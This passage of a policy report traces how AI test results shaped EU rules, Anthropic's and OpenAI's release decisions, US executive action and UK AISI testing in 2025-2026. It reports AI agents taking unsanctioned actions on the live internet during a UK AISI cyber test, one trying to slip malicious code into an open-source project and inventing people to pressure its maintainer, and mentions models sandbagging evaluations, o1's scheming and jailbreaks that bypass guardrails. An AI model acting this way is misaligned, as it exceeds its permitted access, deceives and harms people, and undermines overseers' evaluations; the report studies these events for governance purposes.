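Published findings may more plausibly have changed a requirement about how to test models. The final Code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by doing badly on purpose. The finding that o1 was capable of simple scheming was public by then, and it made this risk more concrete. But researchers had worried about deceptive models for years, and the Code doesn't attribute the requirement to any experiment.

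Official explanations of the Code cite the law rather than tests. The Code justifies its four compulsory risks by citing the Act and international approaches. In a press release quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Commission warned of models "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons". The 2024 recital uses similar wording.

In both the EU and California, the way developers reported dangers influenced the rules more visibly than the dangers themselves did. The Code requires a Framework and a Model Report, documents that the leading companies were already producing. California's legislators did something similar when they required developers to publish their thresholds.

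### People who worked on both

Findings could also have reached the Code without a citation, because some people worked on both the Code and the Report. Three of the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the safety chapter had worked on the January 2025 Report: Bengio, Daniel Privitera (its lead writer) and Marietje Schaake (a senior adviser). A fourth, Nitarshan Rajkumar, appears in the Report's acknowledgements. The first draft of the Code came out three weeks before the Report was finished, so these people were studying the evidence and drafting the rules at the same time.

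They must have known the test results well, but the results may not have changed what they wanted. Bengio, for example, had backed SB 1047 before o1 came out. His group worked on safeguards, while Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. The overlap probably did more to improve the Code's instructions on testing than to determine which risks the Code covers.

### Signatories and enforcement

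More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

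The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to do so, and order a developer to fix problems. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). UK AISI had none of these powers when it published its results in 2024. An alarming test result from the AI Office could directly change a decision, even if it was never published.

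On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as a change from the previous year's cooperative approach. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

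The Commission's capacity to test models is limited. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and had called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

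## Test results and decisions to release or restrict models, 2025 to December 2026

The EU gained the power to restrict dangerous models in August 2026. For most of this period, the company that built a model decided whether to release it. Several companies had set capability thresholds in advance to guide those decisions.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first "high" biology rating

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 all its models ran under the second level, ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, a model had to move up a level if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one, so an inconclusive test was enough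 to require the move.

Claude Opus 4 produced that kind of result. Anthropic wrote in its report on the new safeguards that the model did clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Anthropic later said more specifically that it could no longer be confident that the model wouldn't help people with basic scientific training try to develop such weapons.

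The company added classifiers, which are AI systems that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN information. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them at the limited speed would take long enough to give the company time to notice.

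Opus 4 is one of the best-documented cases of a test result changing a decision. Publishing the results had little effect on that decision, because Anthropic acted on them before releasing them. Publishing the policy did matter, because outsiders could then check whether the company had followed it. Anthropic had also started work on the safeguards before Opus 4 was ready, expecting that one of its next models would need them.

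OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "high" in biological capability. It had predicted in its o3 system card that its models would soon reach that level. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added safeguards as a precaution, and both companies released their models.

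### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

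Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision directly to these findings, but a footnote adds that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its most restrictive release decision so far therefore came from a result that its thresholds did not cover. This supports testing widely but is less encouraging about thresholds, because a company can choose not to restrict a model when no threshold requires it to.

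UK AISI tested the model independently and published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI drew no conclusion about whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

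Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes one of their better arguments, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. UK AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the capability was harmless, because OpenAI's safeguards may have prevented misuse and attackers may need time to adapt. The comparison is a better argument that withholding a single company's model gains only a little time.

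Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company planned to let anyone download the model, and people who have a model's weights can strip out filters like Anthropic's. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up less than a fifth of the capability it had gained. UK AISI reported the same month that filtering the training data of open biological models was effective but that further training could undo it, so Moonshot's protection may not last.

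### The American response

Governments had done little about earlier cyber results. They responded to Mythos within two months.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason given | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 April | Finance ministers and central bankers hold crisis meetings | Attackers could use Mythos against the financial system | Probably Anthropic's announcement |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on early government access to models | Cybersecurity risks from the most advanced models | Published findings and private talks |
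| 12 June | Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Users could bypass the models' guardrails | Unclear |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | The government asked it to | Private preview of the model |

The financial authorities' alarm is the easiest to connect to a publication. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). By August, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had also jointly called for action, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had issued guidance on preparing for AI's growing cyber capabilities (UK AISI, 2026, *Incident Report*). Test results very likely contributed to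 that guidance, because UK AISI works closely with the centre. But UK AISI's own advice after testing Mythos Preview was to install updates, control access and keep logs, which organisations should have been doing anyway.

The June order, Executive Order 14409, was a bigger change. It called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws. The administration had made opposition to AI regulation central to its agenda, as Axios' *AI+ Government* points out, so it seems to have changed its mind. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement.

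That is the most plausible explanation for the timing, but it doesn't show that publication was responsible. Anthropic disclosed on 7 April that it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The order's contents may also have another source. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) calls early government review more or less the Biden administration's 2023 plan. Mythos may have revived an idea that officials had rejected. Nobody seems to have published a survey or interview study of how officials use test results, so anyone studying their motives has to rely on statements, leaks and timing.

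### Export controls and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further, imposing what the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether and restored them on 1 July.

Jones reports that the department was concerned that users could bypass the models' guardrails. If so, the decision rested on the kind of claim about safeguards that UK AISI had been testing since 2024. But this weakness was already known. Simple jailbreaks worked on every model in UK AISI's first published tests, and in February 2026 the institute described an automated attack that worked on the best-defended systems. The weakness could justify controls on an unusually capable model, but it doesn't explain why officials acted against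 one company that week.

The Center for American Progress suggests another motive. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying in court to have it designated a "supply chain risk". The Center concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Without the evidence the department relied on, it is hard to say how much the dispute mattered.

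GPT-5.6 is a clearer case. Before launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of approved partners. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model. The administration approved a wide release on 8 July. OpenAI changed its plan after a private briefing, although it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

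### A framework nobody can read

Critics on the left and right concluded that the US now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-leaning think tank, argued this on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, made the same argument in October. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so his two articles are not independent. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security, another legal site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

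The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September. The administration withheld all 30 records it found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

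Some of this secrecy is defensible, since one of the exemptions the government claimed covers classified information, and a detailed list of the abilities that worry officials could help an attacker. But if everything is secret, developers can't tell what result would lead to a restriction, and outsiders can't tell whether test results matter at all. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, told Politico that the process was "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials' earlier dismissal of the risks, which had left them without the experts they needed.

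### UK AISI's pause and the model it didn't get

In Britain, a test unexpectedly led to an immediate decision. On 28 July UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

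UK AISI's capability test produced a finding about the agent's conduct under unusual conditions. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. UK AISI stopped the related tests within an hour, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and then published what had happened. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and resumed most testing.

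During the pause, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. This looks like a serious setback for testing before release, and it confirms the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 warning about relying on companies' goodwill. The pause alone doesn't explain the omission, because UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access to the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to include foreign partners. Conner's open questions include whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the omission is better evidence of American policy than of Anthropic's attitude to testing. The British government said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

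### Thresholds that developers can rewrite

Developers have repeatedly changed their thresholds, though the Opus 4 case makes them look dependable. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level (ASL-4) by the time it reached the third (ASL-3). *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. Anthropic answered that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4 protections, which is hard for an outsider to check without a definition.

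The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy. The new version dropped the company's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic mainly justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what all frontier developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down.

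Governments normally solve problems like this with rules that bind everyone, and Anthropic's reasoning implies that more than two years of published test results had not persuaded them to do so. By then California's SB 53 required large developers to publish test results and the EU had its Code of Practice, but both let each company choose its own thresholds. However, Anthropic made the change six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, so it could not have considered the strongest government response so far.

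Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the new version of Anthropic's policy in a personal capacity. He expected people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, though it also means the promise was weaker than many people had thought.

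Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. These revisions don't necessarily mean less caution, since a company that set a threshold in 2023 could not have known what models or tests would look like in 2026. But they make the thresholds less useful as evidence that findings influence decisions. If a developer can change a threshold as results come in, a model may stay below it only because the threshold moved.

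High capability ratings don't always lead to restrictions. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 although it classified the model's cyber capability as "critical". Later that month, UK AISI found that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Anthropic had withheld a model in April because of much weaker results. But Anthropic had always planned to release models of that class once it had better safeguards, and software makers had used the intervening months to fix flaws.

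### Redacted evidence and the November pause

The threshold for AI research matters because a company whose models speed up its own research may soon have much more dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In November METR, a testing group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's work on GPT-4, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. It concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

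Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious concern, which Shevlane and colleagues had also raised about publishing test results in 2023, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's central estimate largely on trust. The arrangement was still better than an ordinary system card in one respect, because an outside group saw the data and publicly disagreed with the company.

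Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on results from existing models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

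Acting on a forecast is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma, and Anthropic had done something similar with Opus 4. But outsiders could look at the test scores for Opus 4, whereas they can't inspect a company's expectations about models it has not built. METR's assessment may have contributed to Anthropic's declaration, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

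On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The essay also proposes principles for legislation. Eadiccico (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The decision was more cautious than any that Anthropic's original thresholds had produced, and it came nine months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. The pause doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using unreleased models for its own research, where METR found the acceleration.
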